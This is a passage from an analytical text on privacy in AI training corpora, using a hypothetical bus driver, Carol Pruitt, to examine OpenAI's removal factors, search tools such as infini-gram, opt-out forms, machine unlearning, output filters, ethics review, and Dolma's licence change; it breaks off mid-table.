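Since the corpus does not separate public figures from private people, companies do it later, when a model answers questions. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how the company decides whether to keep information about someone out of ChatGPT's answers. It lists nine factors:

| Factor | What OpenAI considers |
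|---|---|
| Role in public life | Whether the person has a public or professional role, and whether the information relates to it |
| Accuracy | Whether the information is wrong, misleading or incomplete |
| Ongoing relevance | How old it is, and whether it still describes the person's situation |
| Sensitivity | Whether it concerns matters such as health or religion, and whether the person meant to make it public |
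| Public interest | Whether it informs public debate or helps users judge someone's public or professional conduct |
| Impact | Whether it harms the person's private life, safety or opportunities |
| Official sources | Whether it comes from an authority or register, and whether access is still necessary |
| Crime and misconduct | Whether it is up to date, reflects the outcome of the case and still matters |
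| Children | Whether the person was a child when the information was created or published |

Most of these factors resemble those in *Axel Springer* and *Google Spain*. The list is more informative than OpenAI's request form in 2024, where the company promised only to balance privacy with "public interests like access to information", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. But decisions are still hard to predict from the list, because OpenAI states that no single factor is decisive and that one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others.

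Well-known people may find the accuracy factor easier to use, because OpenAI relies on the evidence submitted with a request and does not investigate disputed facts itself. A minister can point to an official biography or a court ruling. But if ChatGPT falsely said that Pruitt had an illness, she might have to send in medical records to disprove it.

Google has published similar criteria for delisting requests to its search engine. It considers whether a page relates to someone's professional life, a past crime, political office or a position in public life, and whether the page is journalism, a government document or something the person wrote. OpenAI's list doesn't mention whether the person wrote the material; its closest criterion is whether they meant to make sensitive information public. Google stops listing a page for searches on the person's name, but an article about the mayor's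 budget remains easy to find through other searches. If OpenAI keeps a fact out of ChatGPT's answers, a user who asks about it gets no link to follow and may not realise that anything is missing.

Companies also draw this line outside removal requests. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, stated in 2025 that a model should give out a public official's office phone number but not a personal one.

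### The wrong birth date

Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, tested these rules before OpenAI published its current factors. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to. It could block information in response to prompts containing Schrems's name, but this would have blocked everything else about him too. noyb also complained that OpenAI did not disclose what data it held on him or where it came from.

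The complaint has not produced a decision on these points. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority to decide the case. In January 2025 the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a team that handles such cases. That is the last entry in noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending about 19 months after the complaint.

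A wrong birthday does little harm by itself, but the case shows why a remedy as crude as blocking all answers about a person does more harm when that person is well known. Few people would lose anything if a company did this for Pruitt, but doing it for a campaigner who has shaped European privacy law would deprive students and journalists of a source of information about that law.

OpenAI has used such blocks. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. The blocks prevented the false claims but also true answers about an elected mayor, and they affected everyone else with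 the same names.

False statements can be more serious for private people, who have no public record to counter them. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT claimed that he had murdered two of his children. That case is also before the Irish regulator, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that whether such an invention is personal data depends on whether it looks factual or fictional to a reader. By that test, both the false murder claim and the false birthday would probably be personal data.

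The two reasons in *Gertz* apply poorly to chatbots. Hood could respond to a newspaper article because he can read the same text as everyone else. A chatbot answers one user at a time, so neither Hood nor his press office would know what answers users had received. A public figure therefore loses much of the advantage that justified the weaker protection.

### Research that uses only public figures

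Many researchers reduce privacy risks by studying only people who are already well known. Wang and Song took the names, occupations, ages, genders and countries of 995 people from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. They state that their study "involved no human subjects" and collected no personal data from private individuals. They did not ask the 995 people for consent.

Alper and colleagues acknowledge that the people in *NAMESAKES* did not explicitly agree to be included. They give four reasons for going ahead:

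1. Everyone in the dataset is a public figure by Wikipedia's standards.
2. The photographs have licences that permit reuse.
3. The dataset is meant to help auditors find out whose faces a model has memorized.
4. The documentation restricts unethical uses.

They also promise to remove anyone who asks. The third reason is the strongest, because nobody could measure the effect of fame without including people of varying fame. The second is weaker, since the photographer usually grants the licence, not the person in the picture.

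The first reason doesn't cover everything the researchers did. They had a language model label the race and gender of all 1,269 people to report how unbalanced the dataset was. They did not release the labels, and reporting the imbalance is useful, but race is special-category data in Europe, even for a film star. Wang and Song's remark about human subjects is similarly limited. It addresses a question that research ethics committees ask, but a politician's age and occupation are still personal data under the GDPR.

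Hong and colleagues used a more careful version of this practice. They named Trump as the most frequently mentioned celebrity, but they replaced names, reworded captions and added false details in their examples from the audit so that readers could not find the people.

All these studies needed a rule for deciding who is public. MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset that Microsoft researchers released in 2016, shows how broad such a rule can be. The researchers started with a list of a million supposed celebrities, selected 100,000 and collected their pictures from search engines. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), the list contained a million people who were notable on the internet, including private individuals. Journalists and outspoken privacy advocates were on it. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, but copies continued to circulate.

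The table compares four definitions of a well-known person.

| Work | Who is on the list | People on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Song | People with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia | 995 |
| Hong and colleagues | Living people with biographies in at least 15 languages | About 48,000 |
| Alper and colleagues | People with an English Wikipedia entry, a standard fact box and at least ten page views | About 190,000, of whom they used 1,269 |
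| MS-Celeb-1M | People notable on the internet | 1 million, of whom the dataset used 100,000 |

The longest of the four lists is about a thousand times as long as the shortest. Pruitt's mayor might not be on any of them despite holding public office, while a retired footballer could be on all of them.

A better list would not have solved the whole problem with MS-Celeb-1M. A journalist who writes about surveillance has entered a public debate, and under *Gertz* she might well be a public figure in it. Critics may then quote her articles and dispute her arguments, but that does not mean anyone may use her face to train the kind of system she writes about. *An Ethical Highlighter* criticises the common assumption that "public persons" give up their right to privacy, and the objection applies even to people who really are famous.

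### Should fame reduce protection?

Accountability is the best reason for treating public figures differently. Voters increasingly ask chatbots questions, and if public figures could have information about themselves removed from training data, those with the most to hide would have the strongest motive to request it. A mayor, for example, would probably start with records of his failures. Historians also need to know how politicians and business leaders used their power.

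Accuracy is another reason to treat public figures differently. If a curator removed most pages about the mayor, a model might still answer questions about him, but less accurately. When many users ask about someone, keeping good sources in the corpus can be safer than removing them.

But fame also increases some dangers. In 2020 a lawyer obtained the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her house and shot her son dead. Congress later passed a law that lets federal judges have their addresses taken off many websites. Strangers have more reason to look for a judge or a film star than for a school bus driver, so a public figure's address may need more protection than Pruitt's.

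Relatives also bear the consequences of a public figure's career. A mayor's daughter who is in treatment for an eating disorder did not run for office, and her illness has no bearing on how her father manages the fire service. A rule that exempted all pages about the mayor would expose her as well.

The unclear boundary between public and private figures is a bigger problem for corpus curators than for courts. A judge considers one person and one publication, and can hear both sides. A curator would have to classify everyone named in billions of pages, and software that checked names against a list would confuse people who share a name. A bus driver named Carol Pruitt might lose her protection if a senator had the same name.

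These arguments are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on the kind of information rather than on how famous someone is. A curator could keep official acts and published work, whoever they concern, and remove home addresses and medical details for everyone. Software would have to recognise an address or a diagnosis, which is hard, but it would not have to decide who is a public figure. This rule would also remove some legitimate reporting, such as coverage of a president's illness. A curator could make exceptions for pages from news organisations and encyclopedias, but that would also keep the story about Pruitt's operation.

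### The mayor and the bus driver

The table below applies OpenAI's factors to three facts about the mayor and one about Pruitt. The outcomes are estimates because OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives each factor.

| Information | Reasons to keep it | Reasons to remove it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor's voting record on the town council | Part of his public role; official source; helps voters | Almost none if it is accurate | Stays |
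| The mayor's home address | Possibly in an official register | Risk to his safety and family; says little about his work | Goes |
| The mayor's diagnosis | Relevant if it affects whether he can do the job | Sensitive; harmful to his private life | Usually goes |
| Pruitt's operation | It appeared in a news story | No public role; sensitive; loses relevance with time | Goes |

A mayor's voting record should remain after he leaves office, because people may want to know who closed a fire station ten years earlier. His address could become relevant if the town required its mayor to live there and someone claimed that he didn't. Even then, voters would need to know only which town he lived in.

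The diagnosis is the hardest of the three. In *Éditions Plon v France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a book by the former doctor of François Mitterrand, who had hidden his cancer from the public while president of France. The court accepted an emergency ban imposed days after Mitterrand's death, when his family was in mourning. But it found that a permanent ban nine months later violated freedom of expression, partly because the public interest in the president's health had begun to outweigh medical secrecy. A mayor has less power than a president, so the case for disclosure is weaker, but there is still a case if he is too ill to work and conceals it. If he announces his illness at a press conference, he has also made it public himself.

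For Pruitt, time matters most. A resident who reads about the fire the week it happens may want to know who was hurt and whether Pruitt needs help. Ten years later, the fire may still interest a local historian, but the operation will hardly matter to anyone except Pruitt and those who might use it against her.

European human rights law can protect a private person's name even in a newspaper archive. *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023) concerned a doctor whom *Le Soir* had named in its report of a fatal car accident he caused in 1994. After he had served his sentence and the article had appeared in the paper's online archive, Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with the letter X. The European Court of Human Rights found that the order did not violate press freedom, since he was not a public figure, the events were long past and the paper could keep the original in its print archive.

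A similar order for Pruitt would change the newspaper's website but not the copies in Common Crawl and Dolma.

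## Can a person find and remove their own information?

Suppose that two years after the fire, a colleague mentions Carol Pruitt's heart surgery, which she never discussed at work. Pruitt wonders whether the colleague learned of it from a chatbot and decides to have the text about it removed from Dolma. Nobody told her the text was there, so she first has to find it.

### Searching trillions of tokens for a name

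A corpus may contain pages that are no longer online, which an ordinary web search would miss. Pruitt could download Dolma and search it herself, but it holds about 11 terabytes of text. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, lets her search it without downloading it.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it works. The software builds a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the places where "Carol Pruitt" occurs are then next to each other in the list. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half contains the phrase, and repeats this with that half. For a corpus of N tokens, it needs about log₂ N steps. Ai2's training data for one of its OLMo 2 models has 4.6 trillion tokens, so

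log₂ (4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 steps,

and a corpus twice as large would need only one more. Pruitt would learn how often her name appears and could read the surrounding text.

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built on infini-gram, starts from a model's answer instead of a name:

1. It finds the longest word sequences in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
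3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping sequences and ranks the documents by relevance.

In tests on 98 conversations, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer, although the program was searching 3.2 billion documents.

The program measures how distinctive a sequence is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Three common tokens, each making up 1% of the corpus, give one in a million, while two rare tokens, each occurring once in a million tokens, give one in a trillion. The method therefore favours names. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model's answer about the singer Celine Dion leads to passages with her date of birth and home town.

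OLMoTrace would help Pruitt only if the model generated text about her. Otherwise, the tool would find nothing, even with the newspaper story in the corpus. Liu and colleagues also point out that a match doesn't prove the model learned a fact from that document.

Both tools look for exact wording. A search for "Carol Pruitt" would miss a page that refers to her only as "Mrs Pruitt" or "the bus driver on Alder Street". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar weakness by changing the names of variables and functions in computer code. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each changed name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Rewriting a news story would probably cause the same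 problem.

Searching is easier when the corpus has a reliable label for each person. The Stack, the code collection that Ai2 used in Dolma, has a search page called "Am I in The Stack?". A programmer types in a GitHub username and gets a list of that account's projects in the dataset. Web pages have no such label, so Carol Pruitt would have to sort through the corpus's mentions of everyone who shares her name.

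### The same search in a stranger's hands

Infini-gram has the same drawback as LAION-5B's search tool, because Pruitt's employer can use it as easily as she can. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in training data easier to expose. A personnel department could search infini-gram for everyone on its staff in minutes, while most employees would never think to search for their own names.

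A curator could reduce the risk of people using a search tool to look up others by limiting what it shows. "Am I in The Stack?" lists a programmer's projects, which are already public under their username, so it reveals little new information. A tool for web text could tell people only whether their name appears until they prove who they are, and then show the pages. But anyone with enough storage can download an open corpus and build an unrestricted index, so limits on the official tool would stop a curious colleague but not a company whose business is collecting personal information.

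### Filling in the form

Pruitt finds three pages in Dolma: the newspaper story, her niece Dana's blog post, and her own post in the heart patients' forum. In the 2023 data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues link to an online form for anyone who wants text from or about them removed. Pruitt can therefore also use it for the newspaper story and the blog post, which she did not write. The data sheet doesn't set a deadline for a decision, describe what Ai2 will accept as proof, or offer an appeal.

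Pruitt would find it hardest to prove that the forum post is hers. She wrote it under a username, so she would have to reveal her identity to Ai2, which previously had no way of connecting her to the post.

Other curators use similar forms. On its page for FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, Hugging Face says that personal information very likely remains and offers a removal form. The company decided not to filter phone numbers because the search patterns matched too many other numbers. If the neighbour's number from the fire story were in FineWeb2, it would stay there until the neighbour found it and asked for its removal.

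*VistaHop* (2026), a set of image questions for testing AI systems, has a more developed procedure. Its maintainers promise to record justified requests in a public change log and remove the images from the next release. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review by a second maintainer who was not involved in it. This is easier for a small test set than for a corpus of billions of pages, but the workload depends on how many requests arrive rather than how many pages there are.

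Few curators publish how many requests they receive. Dolma's first data sheet came out with the corpus, so it could not have included a count. The Stack is an exception. Before releasing its second version in 2024, its makers removed the projects of about 90 users and organisations who had opted out, a tiny share of the accounts in a dataset with many millions of projects. This may be because most programmers don't mind or because most never heard of the option, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

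Pruitt could also write to Common Crawl, from which Ai2 got the pages, but a letter from one person is unlikely to achieve much. A website can use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl's program away in future, but even large publishers, including *The New York Times*, have struggled to get old pages removed. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that articles were still in the archive after their publishers had asked for removal and Common Crawl had told some of them that the work was under way. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, explained that the file format is meant to be permanent. Common Crawl denied misleading the publishers.

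### "We are not hosting any of these images"

In September 2022, an artist who goes by Lapine searched for her face in LAION-5B, the image collection that came before CommonPool. She found photographs that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file, the only use she had agreed to. The doctor had since died, and Lapine did not know how the pictures had reached the web.

Hong and colleagues report that one of LAION-5B's makers replied that the hosting website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The claim about hosting is technically accurate, since LAION-5B is a table of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. If a site deletes a picture, later users of the table get a dead link.

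The reply leaves most of the work to the patient. She has to find the operator of a site she never dealt with, possibly in another country, and persuade them to remove the picture. Other sites may have their own copies. Only the curators could delete the row from the table. Doing so would have immediately stopped the dataset from leading people to the picture, even if the host left it up.

For Dolma, the same reply would not even be technically accurate, because the corpus contains the text of each page.

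### Copies that a removal does not reach

Suppose Ai2 agrees and deletes all three pages. The table shows what this changes.

| Where the text is | Who controls it | Effect of Ai2's removal |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's site and any reposts | The site hosts | None |
| Common Crawl's snapshots | Common Crawl | None |
| Dolma's download page | Ai2 | The new version no longer has the pages, but older versions do unless Ai2 withdraws them |
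| Downloaded copies | Each user | None until the user switches to the new version |
| Corpora built from Dolma | Their curators | None unless they repeat the removal |
| Models already trained | Their developers | None |

The removal may not last even at Ai2. For Dolma 3, Ai2 reprocessed Common Crawl's snapshots, so a page it had deleted from an earlier version could return. To prevent this, a curator has to keep a list of removed pages and check every new corpus against it. The curator also has to protect the list, because anyone who obtained it could use it to find the pages that people wanted to hide.

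Dolma's first licence gave Ai2 some means of reaching the corpus's users. They had to accept the terms before downloading, and the data sheet mentions that Ai2 might email them about critical updates. Anyone who built a new dataset from Dolma also had to file a public report, which would have shown where the text went next. The current, more open licence requires none of this, which makes it harder to pass removals on to people who hold copies of the text.

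The Stack's licence terms require users to move to the newest usable version when the maintainers remove data at someone's request. The maintainers can't check users' copies, so the rule relies on honesty, but a university or company that ignores it is at least breaking an agreement.

Even withdrawing a whole dataset doesn't stop people from using it. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of images of people, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's images of supposed celebrities) and DukeMTMC (surveillance video of people on a university campus), had gone offline in 2019. Researchers kept using both, partly through copies and partly through new datasets derived from them. Someone who downloads a derived dataset under another name may not know that its source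 has been withdrawn.

Recent models still rely on such chains. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Swiss National AI Institute lists the data for Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss universities. The images include 12 million pictures selected from LAION and a recaptioned version of DataComp-1B, which comes from CommonPool. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that they rely on the dataset creators' filtering for images. A person who had a picture removed from CommonPool could therefore still appear in the recaptioned DataComp-1B.

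The same project handles requests from websites more thoroughly. If a site was blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025, the Apertus team removed its pages from all earlier crawls in its data, back to 2013. If Pruitt's forum had been blocking these crawlers at that time, the team would have removed her post without any request from her. But the newspaper might have wanted its pages included, and then its story would have stayed in the data.

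### Retraining the model

The most reliable remedy for a trained model is to train it again without Pruitt's pages, which the law firm Cripps calls "exact unlearning".

Retraining a model for one person is too expensive. At Ai2's estimate of $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model, retraining monthly to process new requests would cost $33 million a year. A developer can instead collect requests and apply them to the next model, at almost no extra cost if it was going to train one anyway. Pruitt would then have to wait for that model, and anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

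Deleting a page from the corpus keeps it out of the next model only if that model is trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues built Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train the Apertus 1.0 models on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens. If the team had deleted a page between the two versions, Apertus 1.5 would still have inherited parameters trained on it. Later training can weaken a model's memory of a page, but it isn't a deliberate removal.

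Developers can also divide the training data so that they have to repeat only part of the training. Ai2's FlexOlmo, released in July 2025, has parts that were each trained separately on a different dataset. If the owner of a dataset withdraws it, Ai2 can switch off that part without retraining the rest. This suits a publisher with its own archive, but it does little for Pruitt, whose operation appears in other people's archives, unless every owner withdraws their whole archive.

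### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning usually means a cheaper approximation. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. A common method trains the model on two sets of text at once and minimises

loss on text to keep − w × loss on text to forget,

where w sets how strongly the model should forget. The adjustment makes the sentences about Pruitt less likely, while the first term is meant to protect everything else. If w is too small, the model still remembers her operation. If it is too large, the model may get worse at related subjects, such as heart surgery in general.

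A method succeeds if the adjusted model resembles one trained without the text. *MUSE*, a benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, compared eight methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most at least partly stopped the model from repeating the text. But for all except one, an outsider could still find strong signs of whether a text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to make the models less capable, and they worked less well as the number of requests grew. This last weakness matters most for personal data, because requests from individuals would arrive continually.

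Information removed by unlearning can also return when a model is compressed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits, and people routinely use it to fit a model on a smaller computer. Before quantization, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization to four bits per parameter, they retained 83%. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding often produced the same values as it would have without unlearning. Someone who compressed such a model to run it on a laptop could unintentionally restore much of the deleted information.

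These experiments removed books and news articles, which leave a much stronger trace than a few pages about one woman. Information about her operation might be easier to erase because the model barely learned it, or harder to target because the developer can't tell which parameters hold it. Either way, a developer would first have to show that the model retained any information about the operation, and it probably retains no such details about most private people.

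A developer can also train a model to refuse questions about someone. Xu and colleagues warn that further training can remove such safeguards once a model's parameters are public. Refusals are therefore more useful in a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. People can ask OpenAI to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, even if they don't have an account. A representative can also apply for them, which would help Pruitt if she were too ill to do it herself. A filter is probably the quickest remedy for her, since OpenAI controls every copy of the models behind ChatGPT. But ChatGPT can also search the web, so the newspaper story has to be removed from there too.

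The developer of a downloadable model has to send the filter to everyone who runs the model. The makers of Apertus planned to do this by regularly publishing a file of hash values that reflects the deletion requests they had received, according to the usage policy quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on an open-source forum. They strongly advised users to download and apply the file every six months.

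A hash value is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but the code doesn't directly reveal the text. The filter could work as follows:

1. Pruitt asks the developers to remove her name.
2. They add the hash of "Carol Pruitt" to the file.
3. A company that runs Apertus downloads the file.
4. The company's software hashes the words and phrases in each answer and removes any that match.

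The company can then block Pruitt's name without receiving a readable list of people who want privacy. But someone who suspects that she is on the list can hash her name and look for the result. If the file contained hashed phone numbers, a fast computer could quickly try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

An exact hash misses "Carol A. Pruitt" and "the bus driver on Alder Street", as infini-gram does. Like OpenAI's name blocks, it would also affect everyone else called Carol Pruitt.

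As of late July 2026, about ten months after the first release, Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated, "Currently no output filter is provided," and gave no reason. The developers may have received no requests that called for a filter, or they may not have built it. Either way, the evidence from Apertus covers only the plan for a filter and doesn't show how well one works.

If a filter does appear, applying it will be voluntary, and someone who wants to find out about Pruitt's health will have no reason to install it. The download page for Apertus 1.5 records that each user accepts the usage policy, and it gives the developers a way to send updates. But a participant in the forum discussion noted that anyone may pass on an unmodified copy under the model's open licence, and that recipients don't have to accept the policy.

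### Is opting out enough?

Opt-out has advantages. Curators don't have to contact billions of people, most of whom may not object. Heart patients who want others to read about their recovery can stay in the corpus, while someone with a stalker can have their information removed. A single request can also protect other people. If Pruitt reported that a hospital's records had ended up on an open website, Ai2 could remove the whole site from the corpus.

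Removal on request works best when people can easily find themselves in the data and prove who they are. Programmers whose code is in the Stack have usernames and a page where they can search for their work, and the dataset's terms require its users to update their copies. Programmers also know what a training dataset is, unlike most people in a news archive.

An opinion article from the privacy association IAPP, *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, questions how much deletion from training data achieves. Deletion does not change existing models, and even a new model may still produce the same information from other sources. The article recommends that developers instead anonymise the data about private people and filter the output. This is a fair criticism of deletion as a way to control a model, but it is weaker for an open corpus, because people can read and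 search the corpus itself, and deletion removes Pruitt's pages from the version that new users download.

The main objection to opt-out policies concerns people who never ask for their information to be removed. Hong and colleagues don't consider these policies meaningful consent, because people first have to know that their information is in a dataset and then find and remove it. They draw on Solove, who argues that people face too many notices and too many hidden uses of their data to manage their privacy one decision at a time. Pruitt would need to repeat her request for FineWeb2, DCLM, Common Crawl and every new corpus that includes the story.

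A rough calculation shows how quickly the protection shrinks. Suppose that 5% of the people who would object learn that they are in a corpus, half of them send a request, they find 80% of the pages about themselves, and the curator grants every request. The share of unwanted pages that disappears is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%.

The numbers are invented, but the first one matters most, and better forms don't raise it. A small child whose picture and diagnosis are in CommonPool can't search for them. A curator who receives few removal requests therefore can't conclude that few people mind.

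## What safeguards do developers and researchers use in place of individual consent?

Few people will ever ask a curator to remove their information, so their privacy depends largely on what curators and researchers do on their own initiative. Some submit their plans to an ethics committee, restrict what users may do with the data, or leave out websites that object to AI training. Others use only text with a free copyright licence. In each case, someone other than the person whose information is in the corpus makes the decision.

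### Ethics review

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that approve research on people before it begins. Under federal rules, a study involves human subjects if researchers interact with living people or obtain identifiable private information about them. Information counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody would record it or make it public, as with a medical record. So researchers who only analyse public web pages often conclude that they don't need a board's approval or anyone's consent.

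Ai2's OLMo project had an ethics committee with members from inside and outside the institute. In the 2023 data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues report that the committee reviewed the plans for Dolma and that the researchers incorporated its recommendations. The data sheet doesn't list these recommendations, so readers can't tell what the committee changed or whether it discussed asking anyone for consent.

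DCLM, the other large web corpus that Ai2 helped build, had no formal ethics review because its builders reasoned that the data was already public as part of Common Crawl. By that logic, no corpus made from Common Crawl would need a review. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the builders' own warning that some pages may hold medical information or private letters that people never meant to publish. A patient whose records leak onto a website did not expect them to become public, so the records could still be private information under the federal definition.

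A review of the corpus also doesn't cover what other researchers later do with it. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied storytelling in Dolma. They used trained models to score about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents for features such as emotion, conflict and inner thought. They determined that the study needed no IRB review because "the data authors could not have an expectation of privacy".

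That argument is about authors. Pruitt's niece Dana may have no expectation of privacy in a blog post she published, but Pruitt, whose diagnosis is in the post, did not publish it.

Johnson and colleagues also released the passages with their scores and Dolma's document identifiers. They acknowledge that someone could use this dataset to retrieve sensitive personal disclosures. For example, a user could sort the passages by emotion, find an account of an illness and look up the rest of the page in Dolma. They justify the release by its value for research on chatbot-generated stories. A review board might have asked them to publish the scores and identifiers without the text. Other researchers could still have matched these with Dolma, but casual readers would have needed an extra step to see the passages.

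The ethics playbook by Smith and colleagues recommends that researchers who collect data from human subjects let a review board decide whether a study is exempt. It also recommends following such boards' practices even if no board has authority over the work.

Feng He (2026) also did not ask people individually, but took more precautions in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, a study of about 400 discussions that mention AI on China's largest forum for lymphoma patients. Anyone can read the forum without logging in, and its terms of use permit research on its posts. A Chinese regulation also exempts research from ethics review if the data is public, lawfully obtained and de-identified, and if the work harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information. It is debatable whether cancer patients' posts are free of such information.

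The published results contain no usernames, and the quotations are translated and paraphrased, so readers can't find the original post by searching for its wording. If Pruitt's forum post had been part of such a study, readers might have learned that a heart patient had dizzy spells but could not easily have traced this to her.

These precautions mainly protect patients from readers of the paper. A commercial language model still processed the raw discussions, including text from screenshots that members had uploaded. Corpus curators would also struggle to copy the method, because they publish the exact wording of billions of pages.

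### What a data sheet is for

A data sheet is a list of standard questions that the makers of a dataset answer when they publish it. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and who will maintain it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, basing it on the documents that come with electronic components. Answering the questions should make the dataset's makers think about each one, and the answers help others decide whether the data suits their purpose.

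Data sheet questions are useful even when the answers are poor, because they can help readers notice what is missing. Asked whether Dolma complies with the GDPR, Soldaini and colleagues don't answer yes or no, but list precautions such as removing personal information that software can reliably detect. In DCLM's data sheet, the reply to a question about whether the people in the data consented begins by stating that the builders respect robots.txt files, which set crawling rules for websites and don't show whether individuals consented.

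A data sheet mainly helps people who could act on Pruitt's behalf, such as auditors, journalists and regulators. They can hold a curator to a written statement, which they can't do with a company that publishes nothing about its training data. Pruitt herself will probably never read the data sheet, and it doesn't change what the corpus contains.

### Dolma's change of licence

Several of the precautions in Dolma's data sheet depended on its original licence, which Ai2 replaced eight months later with ODC-By, the current licence. Ai2 had written the original as part of ImpACT, a family of licences that set stricter terms for riskier material, and rated Dolma as medium risk. The table compares the two licences.

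| | ImpACT, from August 2023 | ODC-By, since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the corpus unchanged | Forbidden | Allowed with attribution |
| Forbidden uses | Several, including some that might be discriminatory | None |
| Datasets built from Dolma | Had to carry the same limits on use | May have a different licence, with attribution to Dolma |
| Reporting | A public impact report for each new dataset | None |

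Ai2's *Making a switch* explains that Ai2 changed Dolma's licence because feedback from researchers persuaded it that their work needed a more flexible one. They had used Dolma in ways Ai2 did not expect, such as predicting which data closed models had trained on, training multilingual models and looking for cheaper training methods. The announcement's only comment on privacy is that Ai2 had removed PII and hateful content with the tools it had, and that the technology is not perfect.

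The new terms also lifted the restrictions on copies of Dolma that people had already downloaded.

The ban on discriminatory uses was probably a weak protection in practice. It might have covered an employer who searched Dolma for staff with heart conditions, but Ai2 would first have had to learn of the search, and Pruitt could not have enforced a contract between Ai2 and her employer.

The loss of the impact reports may matter more, because it also means losing a record of where the text went. Johnson and colleagues only had to credit Dolma under ODC-By. The first licence would have required them to file a report on their 13 million passages and pass on its limits to everyone who downloaded them.

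Ai2's reasons support free copying and modification more than they support dropping every limit. None of the research uses in the announcement seems to require using the data to discriminate. Ai2 could have allowed copying and kept the ban on discriminatory use, although non-standard terms would still have made Dolma harder to combine with other datasets.

### How robots.txt works

Licences apply after a curator has collected the text. A website's robots.txt file can tell crawlers not to fetch a page in the first place. Two lines are enough to close a whole site to Common Crawl:

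```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names Common Crawl's crawler, and the second covers every page. An asterisk in the first line would apply to all crawlers, and a path such as /members/ in the second would close only that part of the site.

The robots.txt convention dates from the mid-1990s, when operators mainly wanted to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. Major search engines follow it, but the file can't block anyone, and its legal weight differs between countries. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a large empirical study, found that scrapers' compliance was selective.

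Each server name has its own file, so a company that stores pictures on several servers needs several files. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) looked for these files on servers belonging to the top 50 domains in an image-text dataset. Of 96,436 requests, 84% returned a non-empty file, and the figure was 90% in a larger sample. Image hosts therefore use the system, but someone who uploads a family photograph to a host has no control over the host's file.

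The rules can also block specific crawlers but not specific uses. An operator can't let Common Crawl preserve a page for historians while forbidding its use in a language model. Blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, doesn't keep a page from OpenAI if Common Crawl may still copy it and give the copy to anyone.

### The rise in restrictions

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced how websites changed their rules once AI training became widely known. They studied about 14,000 of the sites behind C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, another web corpus. These were the sites that supplied the most text and a random sample of 10,000 sites found in all three corpora. The researchers compared monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

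The table shows how much of the text came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the crawlers in the study.

| Text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
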